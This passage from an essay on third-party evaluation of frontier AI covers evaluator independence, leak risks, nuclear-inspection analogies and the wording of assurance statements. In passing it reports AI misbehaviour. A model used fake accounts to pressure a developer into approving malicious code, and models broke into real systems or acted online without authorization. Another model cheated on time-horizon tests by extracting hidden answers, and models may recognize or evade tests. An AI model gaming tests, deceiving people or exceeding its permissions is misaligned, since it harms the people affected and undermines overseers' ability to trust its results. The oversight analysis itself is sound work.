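|---|---|---|---|
| One shared evaluator | The same body as everyone else | Lowest | One mistake, or one captured evaluator, misleads every party at once |
| One evaluator that any party can veto | A body it had the chance to reject | Low, though choosing takes time | Parties strike out the toughest candidates, or never agree |
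| A joint team | Its own member of the team | Moderate | Members soften the report until everyone can sign it |
| One evaluator per party | Only its own | Highest, for the developer as well | The developer, or its government, turns some of them away |
| Shared fact-finding, separate judgment | Whoever collects the facts | Moderate | The facts are too sensitive to share, or the collector misses something |

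METR's four-company report of May 2026 is the closest example of a shared evaluator. But METR avoided comparing the companies, so the report is weak evidence that they would rely on METR to police one another. OpenAI uses four assessors, but each studies a different subject, so none gives a second opinion on another's work.

An incident from 2026 shows why parties might share facts but judge them separately. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models had noticed they were being tested.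 A customer who heard only one opinion would not have known the explanation was disputed.

### What a second opinion adds

In the earlier Bayesian example, an outsider starts with a 10% estimate of the risk, and a sound evaluator passes 95% of acceptable systems and 20% of risky ones. One pass lowers the risk to 2.3%. Now suppose a second evaluator, just as sound, also passes the system, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Of 1,000 systems, both evaluators pass 4 risky ones and about 812 acceptable ones, so:

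chance of risk after two independent passes = 4 / (4 + 812) ≈ 0.5%

If the second evaluator makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its pass adds nothing and the risk stays at 2.3%. Real evaluators probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of cases in which the second simply reproduces the first's result, and let m and a again be the shares of risky and acceptable systems that each evaluator passes:

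chance that both pass a risky system = s × m + (1 − s) × m²

chance that both pass an acceptable system = s × a + (1 − s) × a²

If their results coincide in this way half the time, both evaluators pass 12 of the 100 risky systems and about 834 of the 900 acceptable ones. The risk after two passes is about 1.4%, so the overlap halves the benefit the outsider gets from the second opinion.

Evaluators can easily share mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on a model's chain of thought. A second evaluator that asked the same question would have received the same doubtful answer. Shared tools have a similar effect. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and suggest that it could become the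 industry standard. That would make evaluations cheaper and easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect could then skew all its users' results in the same direction.

A weaker evaluator with its own methods can therefore lower the risk more than a strong one that copies the first evaluator. Suppose the second evaluator misses half of all risky systems, far more than the first, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Passes from both then lower the risk to 1.2%, slightly below the 1.4% after passes from two equally good evaluators whose results coincide half the time.

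### Doubts about competence and doubts about loyalty

So far the outsider has doubted only the evaluators' competence, and so needs a second evaluator that works differently. Who sends the second evaluator hardly matters in that case, but it matters a great deal if the outsider doubts the first one's loyalty.

An insurer that sees a 30% chance that an evaluator is captured puts the risk at 4.8% after one pass. A pass from a second evaluator that it considers equally likely to be captured, for unrelated reasons, lowers its estimate to 2.3%, the same as one pass from an evaluator it trusts completely. But if the developer chose and paid both, whatever captured one has probably captured the other. If they are always captured together, the second pass lowers the insurer's estimate only to 3.8%.

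The rival developer in the same example is more suspicious, with a 70% estimate of the chance of capture, and will go ahead only if it puts the risk below 5%:

| Who has passed the system | Rival's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| One evaluator it suspects | 7.9% |
| Two it suspects, for unrelated reasons | 6.2% |
| Three it suspects, for unrelated reasons | 4.9% |
| Its own evaluator | 2.3% |
| Its own evaluator and one it suspects | 1.8% |

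One evaluator that the rival trusts is more useful to it than three it doesn't trust. Once the rival has its own evaluator, the other evaluator's opinion adds little.

One party's evaluator can also be useful to others. The public might discount a fail from a rival's evaluator, but would find a pass very convincing. Citizens may therefore not need their own evaluator if someone with a motive to complain has done a thorough evaluation and publishes the result.

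### More evaluators, more leaks

Suppose each evaluator that holds a developer's secrets has a 3% chance of leaking something important, through a break-in, carelessness or a disloyal employee. If five evaluators have the same secrets:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

The 3% figure is invented, but METR's two near misses of 2026 make it hard to dismiss. In the first, according to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, using an app that AI had written. A fault in the app silently switched off the login, and an attacker who found it asked an agent for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous amounts of credit, and because the model's developer had supplied the credits free, so METR had no spending limit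 to hit.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. METR shut down nearly all its public services. One of them had a bug that could have exposed unpublished test data, and METR restored that service a few days later without having noticed the bug. Some sensitive model data had accidentally been stored in the service's database. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had probed the service earlier but apparently missed the bug.

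METR is more careful than many organizations of its size. It holds a security certification, and according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it sorts information into six confidentiality levels and limits who knows the most sensitive material. An evaluator set up in a hurry to serve one more government might be less secure, and thieves can target the evaluator with the weakest defenses.

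The tests can also cause harm. Evaluators often run a model without some of its safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

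### When is another evaluator worth it?

The next table assumes that evaluators are equally sound, make unrelated mistakes, and each have a 3% chance of a leak. The middle columns give counts for 1,000 systems, of which 100 are risky and 900 are acceptable.

| Number of evaluators | Risk after all of them pass a system | Risky systems that all of them pass | Acceptable systems that at least one fails | Chance of a leak |
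|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 20 | 45 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4 | 88 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 128 | 9% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 0.03 | 204 | 14% |

The second evaluator catches 16 risky systems that the first missed. The third catches about 3 more and the fifth almost none, yet each adds nearly the same risk of a leak. Leaving aside fees and false alarms, a second evaluator is worthwhile when:

0.016 × harm from a risky system > 0.03 × harm from a leak

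So a second evaluator is justified only if the risky system would be at least about twice as harmful as the leak. If the two evaluators' results coincide half the time, the system has to be nearly four times as harmful. To justify a third evaluator with unrelated mistakes, it has to be about nine times as harmful. Even a third is easy to justify if the danger is a catastrophe and the secret is a benchmark score. But it may be unclear whether a second is justified if the secret is itself dangerous, such as a way past the safeguards on biological weapons.

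The table overstates how much the later evaluators add, because there are only so many ways to test a model and a fifth team will probably repeat something the others did. More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If a developer had to pass all five evaluations, 23% of its acceptable systems would fail at least one, and the developer would soon lobby for easier tests.

On these figures, two evaluators with different methods resolve most doubts about competence. Adding more is worthwhile mainly when an important party would otherwise ignore the verdict, and that party might be satisfied with a say in choosing one of the first two.

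### Inspectors a country can refuse

Governments have tried most of these designs on nuclear weapons, where a false assurance could be disastrous and inspectors may see military secrets.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It serves as a shared evaluator for almost the whole world, but under its standard agreement each country may reject individual inspectors or withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the IAEA's board can consider the matter. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, though he acknowledged the agreement formally allowed it.

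Iran, the country under inspection, vetoed inspectors whose expertise made them useful to everyone else. OpenAI has a similar power over the members of Transluce's team. An AI agreement could let the developer and each relying party reject a fixed number of evaluators from a list drawn up by someone else. The developer could then exclude one or two people it feared, but it couldn't keep rejecting evaluators until only lenient ones were left.

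### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programs that worried each other and their neighbors. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Later that year the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement under which both agencies inspect. The agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each has to reach its own conclusions.

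Having both ABACC and the IAEA inspect the same plants is worthwhile because ABACC lets each country send its own inspectors, while the IAEA reassures everyone else. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, accepted this kind of arrangement as a temporary alternative to stricter IAEA inspections for countries that want to buy sensitive equipment.

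Even this arrangement has not ended disputes over secrets. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology, and the IAEA eventually agreed to procedures that did not require a full view of the centrifuges. The two countries' presidents had also toured each other's enrichment plants in the late 1980s, before joint inspection began, so joint inspection may have done more to strengthen existing trust than to create it.

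### Counting warheads

Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia each sent their own inspectors to the other's bases, up to 18 times a year, instead of using a neutral evaluator. They also exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, so inspectors arrived with a specific claim to check, such as the number of warheads on one missile. The host could cover the warheads, because the inspectors needed to count them but not to see how they worked.

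This was possible because the claim was so narrow. A rival developer may be able to learn whether a training run has stopped from an equally narrow inspection. But an inspector checking the claim that "the risk is low" has nothing comparable to a warhead to count.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later. Good inspectors could not preserve the treaty once one side no longer wanted inspections.

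### Shared data about nuclear tests

The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signing in 1996 and has never come into force, but its monitoring system works. More than 300 stations and laboratories detect vibrations, sounds and radioactive particles in the air. A center in Vienna sends the data and its own analysis to every country that has signed. Under the treaty, countries themselves make the final judgment about what an event was.

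Experts with the same kind of data can reach different conclusions. After North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, South Korea's defense ministry estimated its explosive power at about 50 kilotons, while NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, first estimated 120. Observers could agree that a test had taken place without resolving this difference.

Open data can also help outsiders correct a government. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site was a secret nuclear test. Seismologists outside the government used recordings from several countries to show that the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the site. The Central Intelligence Agency later accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

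Countries can record seismic waves from abroad without permission, but most of the evidence about an unreleased model has to come from its developer. Shared fact-finding in AI would therefore need at least one collector that the developer gives access to and the other parties trust to report everything. But the collector would not have to decide what the evidence means, which is what people argue about most.

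### Britain's dispute with Washington

Britain already had its own evaluator, AISI, when it lost access to American models in September 2026. AISI had tested Anthropic's models before, and in April it published results showing that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on September 1 without letting AISI test it first, though comparable American organizations did get access.

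On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The dispute had at first looked like one company's refusal. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official who explained the request by saying "Because they’re American companies" and added that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the dispute had by then spread to Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

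The White House reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The reversal came 17 days after the Politico story but 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. In a written answer published on December 3, a minister said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026).

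None of the reported reasons concerned AISI's competence. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, said it had more capacity than its American counterpart. Britain had a capable evaluator it trusted completely but still learned nothing about the model, because AISI has no legal power to demand access. After months of talks, the European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that September, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. If every government has its own evaluator, the evaluators may publish verdicts on "Mythos" that refer to different models.

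Britain could have relied on the American tests, which might have been just as good, but an American agency would have had little reason to study, say, the risks to British hospitals. After this dispute, a British minister who already doubted that Washington would share bad news promptly also had more reason for doubt. As a compromise, American testers could go first and AISI second, with the release waiting for both. Britain would then have its own verdict, but the developer would have to release later.

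### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, several organizations vouched for a discovery without publishing any evidence. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected.

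*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 three American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. One of the agencies was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's most sensitive networks and also spies on other countries' communications. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

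The two companies and two governments may provide fewer than four independent confirmations. The joint statement does not say whether the companies found the same weaknesses or checked each other's work. Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had worked through the discovery themselves or had read an American assessment of it. Britain's confirmation is an independent second opinion only if they did the mathematics themselves, because relying on the NSA's assessment would have repeated any mistake the NSA made.

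Mathematical findings can be much easier to check than a claim about losing control of AI. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written about earlier discoveries, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers a key. An attack that only saves some time is harder to verify. A computer can check the proof, but an expert may still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one. For a complete attack, one competent checker is nearly enough and a leak would be very damaging, so the argument for several checkers has to depend on whom each one is loyal to.

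Many people doubt the NSA's loyalty to ordinary users. In 2014 America's civilian standards agency, NIST, dropped a random-number generator from its standards after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had weakened it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government. A few academics sworn to secrecy about the method would add little to the NSA's mathematics. But if they said publicly that the official advice was sound, a bank in Brazil might trust them more than it would trust an American or British intelligence agency.

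Most people could act on this verdict without much trust in anyone, because the advice was to switch sooner to new standards they had to adopt anyway. A verdict that a company should stop a profitable training run would need much better support.

### What rivals would accept

Rival developers have already given each other limited access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. Each company published a result that flattered its competitor. But the models were already on sale, so neither company gave up much. Both would probably be more reluctant to give a rival access to unreleased models, training records and staff interviews, because in 2026 both worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to a rival.

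For a pacing commitment, a rival's main doubt is about the evaluator's loyalty. Using its own evaluator would best settle that doubt, but the other company would never give a competitor's employees that much access. The best substitute is probably an independent body over which each company has a limited number of vetoes. The body would place a separate team at each company, and both teams would answer the same few questions on the same day, such as whether a training run above an agreed size had taken place. A rule against embedding the same person at two competitors need not prevent this, as long as the teams do not share what they learn about the companies' methods.

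An insurer or a large customer could do without its own evaluator, because its doubts are mostly about competence. It could rely on the shared evaluator and occasionally pay for a second opinion that uses different tests. Legislators such as the British committee that asked for METR's full report might ask a public body like AISI to read it for them.

### What the United States and China would accept

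A government that made its close ally wait for a model is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators examine one. China would have equally good reasons to keep American evaluators out, and it would probably not accept METR, which is American and relies on the goodwill of American companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could be an "honest broker", because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) likewise describes it as keeping Britain in touch with both. But a Chinese official could point out that Britain heard about the cryptographic discovery through classified American channels, and that AISI lost access to American models when Washington objected. Britain may therefore be neutral enough to host talks between the two powers, but not to inspect them.

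New START suggests that the two powers might accept each other's inspectors if the claim being checked is narrow and the inspectors see very little else. For instance, they could count the chips in a declared data center without looking at any model. The count would not show whether a model is safe, but it might be enough for an agreement to limit large training runs. A multinational body could inspect alongside them for the benefit of other countries, as the IAEA does in Argentina and Brazil.

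Shared tests look more realistic than a shared evaluator for judging safety. AISI plans to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. China could run a published test on its own models without having to trust Britain, and American scientists could criticize the test without seeing those models. But each side would still have to take the other's word for the results, unless someone found a way to prove that the other side had run the right test on the right model.

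## How should a public statement about private findings be worded?

When several parties share one evaluator, most of them see only what it publishes and cannot ask follow-up questions. Readers can come away with a false belief even if every published sentence is true, especially if the developer chooses which sentence to quote.

### True statements that mislead

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up its research was in line with current trends, and added that external testing by METR had produced consistent findings. METR (2026) wrote that it had relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It supplemented these with its own tests, for which it had ten business days. A reader of Anthropic's statement would think METR had run experiments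 and reached the same answer independently, but the two organizations had largely looked at the same numbers.

Readers also tend to take "evaluated by" to mean "approved by". METR (2026) tried to prevent this in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 by stating that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". A customer who hears only that METR evaluated a model before release will not know about such caveats.

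Omitting the date of findings can mislead readers as much as omitting their scope. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 recorded observations from September 23, but METR published it on November 9, four days after its assessment of Anthropic's research pace. Without the September date, readers would naturally take the summary as the newer view. METR (2026) gave that date at the start, referred readers to the better-informed assessment, and told them that the same version of the model appears there as "Model 3 Early".

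An evaluator can truthfully report "no evidence of danger" even if its tests were unlikely to detect a danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would find the ability 80% of the time when it is present, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.2%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9.1%.

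METR (2026) was more careful about Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, then reported that the tasks could not provide one. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but readers could see that the tests alone did not establish this.

Even a precise figure can mislead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model often cheated, for example by extracting the hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It published all three figures and said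 that none was a robust measurement. A company could have quoted only the lowest figure to make the model look safe, or only the highest to impress customers.

### Words for probability

In 1951, American intelligence analysts all agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

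Published scales help only if readers know which one applies. In current American intelligence reports, "unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same word for anything from 0% to 33%, and Anthropic's staff survey of early 2026 defined it as anything below 50%.

The difficulty grows when an argument combines several such words. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and its catastrophic effects as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who applied the American intelligence scale, treating "somewhat likely" as "likely", would put the chance of the misalignment at 5% to 20% and the chance that mitigation fails at 20% to 45%. The chance of both would be 1% to 9%. Anthropic may have meant a much lower probability, so anyone who quotes the phrases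 should also quote their definitions.

Changes in wording are just as hard to interpret. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Customers could not tell from the new wording whether the risk had doubled or increased tenfold.

American intelligence analysts also have to keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. METR said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That could mean a firm estimate of 30%, or a guess of 10%, which one more week of testing might overturn. A government might start preparing in the first case and order more tests in the second.

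An average can also hide a disagreement inside the evaluator. Journalists will usually shorten "most of the METR team concluded" to "METR concluded". The evaluator can make the minority view harder to omit by reporting how many people disagreed and what they thought. It should also explain any changes of mind. METR published two versions of its May review with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

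### What a redaction note lets a reader infer

A useful note covers which powers the developer held over the text, whether it used them, and whether the result affected the conclusions. METR's notes from 2026 differ on all of these, because the contracts behind them differed:

| METR's publication | Company's power over the text | What happened | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May | Remove or anonymize its own non-public information | Companies removed some supporting details | METR has marked any gap that it considered highly relevant |
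| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Approve the post | METR changed no conclusions or tone | METR stands by the text, but OpenAI could have blocked a harsher one |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version | METR accepts every sentence, though Anthropic may have written some of them |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes | The conclusions are the ones METR submitted |

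Readers learn nothing from Anthropic's decision not to veto the October review, because a vetoed review would not have been published. The absence of redactions is more informative, since METR could have published a redacted review.

A note saying that little was redacted also doesn't show that a review was thorough. Jurkovic and colleagues called the October review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment of research pace, but that assessment drew on eleven weeks of records and interviews. A reader who judged the two by how little Anthropic had removed would therefore put more trust in the less thorough one.

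The evaluator itself judges which redactions matter, but it can help readers assess that judgment by listing the kinds of material that were removed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, did this in an online comment about a report on an OpenAI model. He said the redactions included details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, and that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

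In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence under separate headings. This is good practice, but the public list included preliminary results from METR's unreleased tests, which readers presumably could not inspect. A third heading for the evaluator's own unpublished evidence would solve this problem.

### Correcting "less than two"

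METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how an evaluator can correct an impression while keeping most of the evidence private. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, but it was less sure in the private version.

The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Readers could therefore take the public sentence to mean that the company was below its own threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim to investors on August 14.

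METR suggested replacing "less than two" with "roughly two", Brinsa reports, after one indicator came out at 1.97. It did not call the original wording false, and both phrases are true of 1.97. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that finely, as the wide interval around METR's own benchmark estimate showed. "Less than two" therefore implied a clear result when the measurement was too close to call.

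A competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a better model from the number 1.97. An evaluator can often reveal even less. It can disclose no figures and say only that the public sentence is more confident than the private text, or it can propose new wording without explaining why. If readers need a number, the evaluator can give a rounded range based on several confidential figures, as long as nobody can work out any one of them from the range.

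Anthropic could have prevented part of this correction, because it had the right to redact any non-public information from the review. A contract should at least protect the evaluator's right to say that a public claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since that judgment reveals no trade secrets. The contract should also set a deadline, because investors who read Benzinga's story had to wait 12 weeks for METR's review, and many probably never saw it.

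Even "roughly two" leaves a reader wondering what the comparison is with. Four accounts of Anthropic's speed used different baselines:

| Source | Twice as fast as what? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, as Benzinga paraphrased it | The same work without AI |
| Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| METR's November assessment | Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
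| Cotra's summary of that assessment | Anthropic's rate over the previous twelve months |

The choice of baseline can change the answer. On METR's October estimates, Anthropic was progressing at about 2 times its earlier rate and would have managed about 1.2 times without AI. So:

speed-up compared with the earlier rate ≈ 2

speed-up compared with working without AI ≈ 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

"Twice as fast" and "not yet twice as fast" can therefore both be true of the same company in the same month. Although Cotra works at METR, her summary shortened METR's nineteen-month baseline to twelve and omitted that the finding concerned well-specified tasks. If a colleague can change or omit such details within a day, a newspaper will too, so they belong in the same sentence as the number.

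Cotra disclosed that she had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted report. After comparing the public version with Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that week that it might do so "imminently". In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The policy covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so an evaluator who reports on the threshold should say which kind it means.

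### Borrowing from accountants

Accountants have a small set of standard phrases for opinions about private records, and the wording depends on which of two levels of work they did. For *reasonable assurance*, the level of an ordinary audit, they gather enough evidence to make a serious mistake unlikely, then state that the accounts are fairly presented. For *limited assurance*, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit, then say only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

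The wording used for limited assurance is deliberately weak. A ten-day evaluation based mainly on the developer's own figures would justify no more than limited assurance, so the public statement about it should be worded just as weakly.

Accountants also choose between four kinds of opinion. They consider whether they found a problem or could not get the evidence, and how much of the accounts it could affect:

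| Opinion | When an accountant gives it | A comparable finding about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no serious problem | The claim that the risk is low holds up |
| Qualified | A serious problem or gap is confined to one area | The claim holds up, except for one kind of risk |
| Adverse | Problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading | The claim that the risk is low is wrong |
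| Disclaimer | The missing evidence could change the whole picture | The developer withheld records on which the answer depends |

METR's review of the August report was close to a qualified opinion, since METR accepted that the risk was low but had doubts about the early warning threshold. Its May review is harder to classify because it amounts to a favorable opinion on the risk and an adverse one on Anthropic's argument. An evaluator should say whether it is judging the risk or the developer's argument. METR has already borrowed some of this vocabulary, referring to a "qualified" redaction statement in its four-company report.

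The disclaimer is the most useful of the four for AI, because developers control access. Without it, an evaluator that cannot see enough has to give a pass or a fail without the evidence for either, and one that hopes to be invited back will probably write a vague pass. A disclaimer lets it state that it has no opinion because the developer did not give it enough access. Leaving a subject out of the scope, as METR did with the alignment of Opus 5.5, is different. Nobody had asked METR for an opinion on that subject, so the omission is not evidence about Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

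International auditing standards also cover clients who restrict an audit after it has begun. The auditor asks the client to lift the restriction and, if the client refuses, tells the people who oversee management. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns where practicable and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Anthropic imposed a comparable restriction when it dropped METR's planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Under similar rules, METR would have given an opinion on research pace and explicitly disclaimed one on the division of computing power.

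A disclaimer puts pressure on a company only if somebody reacts to it. American securities regulators generally do not accept a public company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so companies work hard to avoid one. The US Department of Defense received a disclaimer every year from 2018 to 2024, and Congress kept funding it. AI developers in late 2026 were in roughly the same position, with little to lose from a disclaimer. Insurers and large customers could change that by announcing in advance that they will treat a disclaimer as a failed evaluation.

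"Fairly presented" is meaningful because long accounting rules define it. AI has no settled equivalent of those rules, for the reasons Cotra gives, so an AI evaluator that borrows the accountants' four labels also has to write out the standard it used.

### Scoring a company that withholds access

Ratings and scorecards make this problem harder because every company needs an entry. Shlegeris describes a dilemma in which giving a company a best-guess score rewards it for hiding bad news, but a deliberately low score is not an honest estimate.

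Suppose an evaluator scores companies' security from 0 to 100, and companies that reveal nothing have an average true score of 50. If the evaluator gives silent companies a 50, a company with a true score of 30 gains 20 points by staying silent. If it gives them a 10, the same company gains 20 points by disclosing. But a company with a true score of 70 and a good reason for secrecy then gets a 10, and everyone who works there knows the score is wrong.

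Buck expects companies to exploit this by saying the evaluator has no idea what is going on. He thinks this would be especially persuasive to employees and others who can see the private facts. He still finds it plausible that evaluators should try to get outsiders to accept assessments that assume the worst.

The dilemma arises when a single score is used both to estimate a company's security and to penalize it for withholding information. An evaluator can avoid much of it by publishing two results. For the silent company, it could disclaim an opinion on security, adding that what it saw was consistent with any score from 10 to 85, and separately grade the access the company gave as poor. Nobody inside the company could call that range false. An insurer could still set the company's premium as if the true score were 10, and the company could lower the premium by opening its records. The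 insurer, which bears the loss, would then impose the penalty, and the evaluator would not have to publish an estimate it didn't believe.

This works less well in a newspaper, where a league table will get more attention than a table of ranges and disclaimers. An evaluator that has to publish a single score should label it a score for demonstrated security, because a company can have good reasons as well as bad ones for not demonstrating its security.

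### A weak statement, rewritten

Consider a typical announcement about an invented company:

> Independent experts reviewed Model C and found no evidence of catastrophic risk.

The evaluator could have written this instead:

> This qualified opinion is valid until July 31, 2027. From March 2 to April 16, 2027, four of us examined whether Company A's internal use of Model C could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control before July 31. We did not examine misuse by customers, theft of the model, or any later model. We tested the version that staff were using on March 9 and could read its reasoning. We also read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and interviewed nine employees we selected. Company A supplied the monitoring records, and we could not check that they were complete. We put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1 in 2,000, and would not be surprised by anything from 1 in 20,000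 to 1 in 200. Our confidence is moderate, because most of our tests involved coding and staff also use the model for other work. One of us puts the chance above 1 in 100, because the model may have recognized our tests. Her reasons are in the appendix. We give no opinion on whether Company A's safety research is keeping up with its models, because the company refused to show us how it divides its computing power. Company A could remove confidential information from this report but could not block it or change our conclusions. It removed a figure for training costs and a description of a weakness in its monitoring. Only the weakness is important to our estimate. From public evidence alone, we could have said only that the chance was below 1 in 50. This opinion lapses early if Company A starts using a more capable model or monitors less than 95% of Model C's work. We would raise our estimate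 if the model's visible misbehavior fell sharply and nobody could explain why. A central fund paid us a fee fixed in advance.

Almost none of this would help a competitor or an attacker. The mention of a monitoring weakness comes closest, and Company A could ask the evaluator to withhold that sentence until the company has fixed the weakness.

Nobody can calculate a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe, which is why the estimate is given as a wide range. Calling the risk "low" involves the same guesswork without showing readers how much of it there is. If the evaluators cannot agree even on a range, they should say that they are not giving an opinion on the size of the risk and report only what they observed.

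The comparison with public evidence is unusual, but relying parties may find it the most useful line in the statement. It lets them distinguish what they could have worked out from published material and what they have to take on trust. A reader who thinks the evaluator is captured can use the public-evidence estimate of 1 in 50 instead, if someone else has checked that evidence. The private evidence lowered the estimate considerably, so a suspicious insurer would know that most of the reassurance depends on trusting the evaluator.

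The condition about misbehavior comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to evade detection. A reader who didn't know this would take a sudden improvement as good news.

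### How developers may quote it

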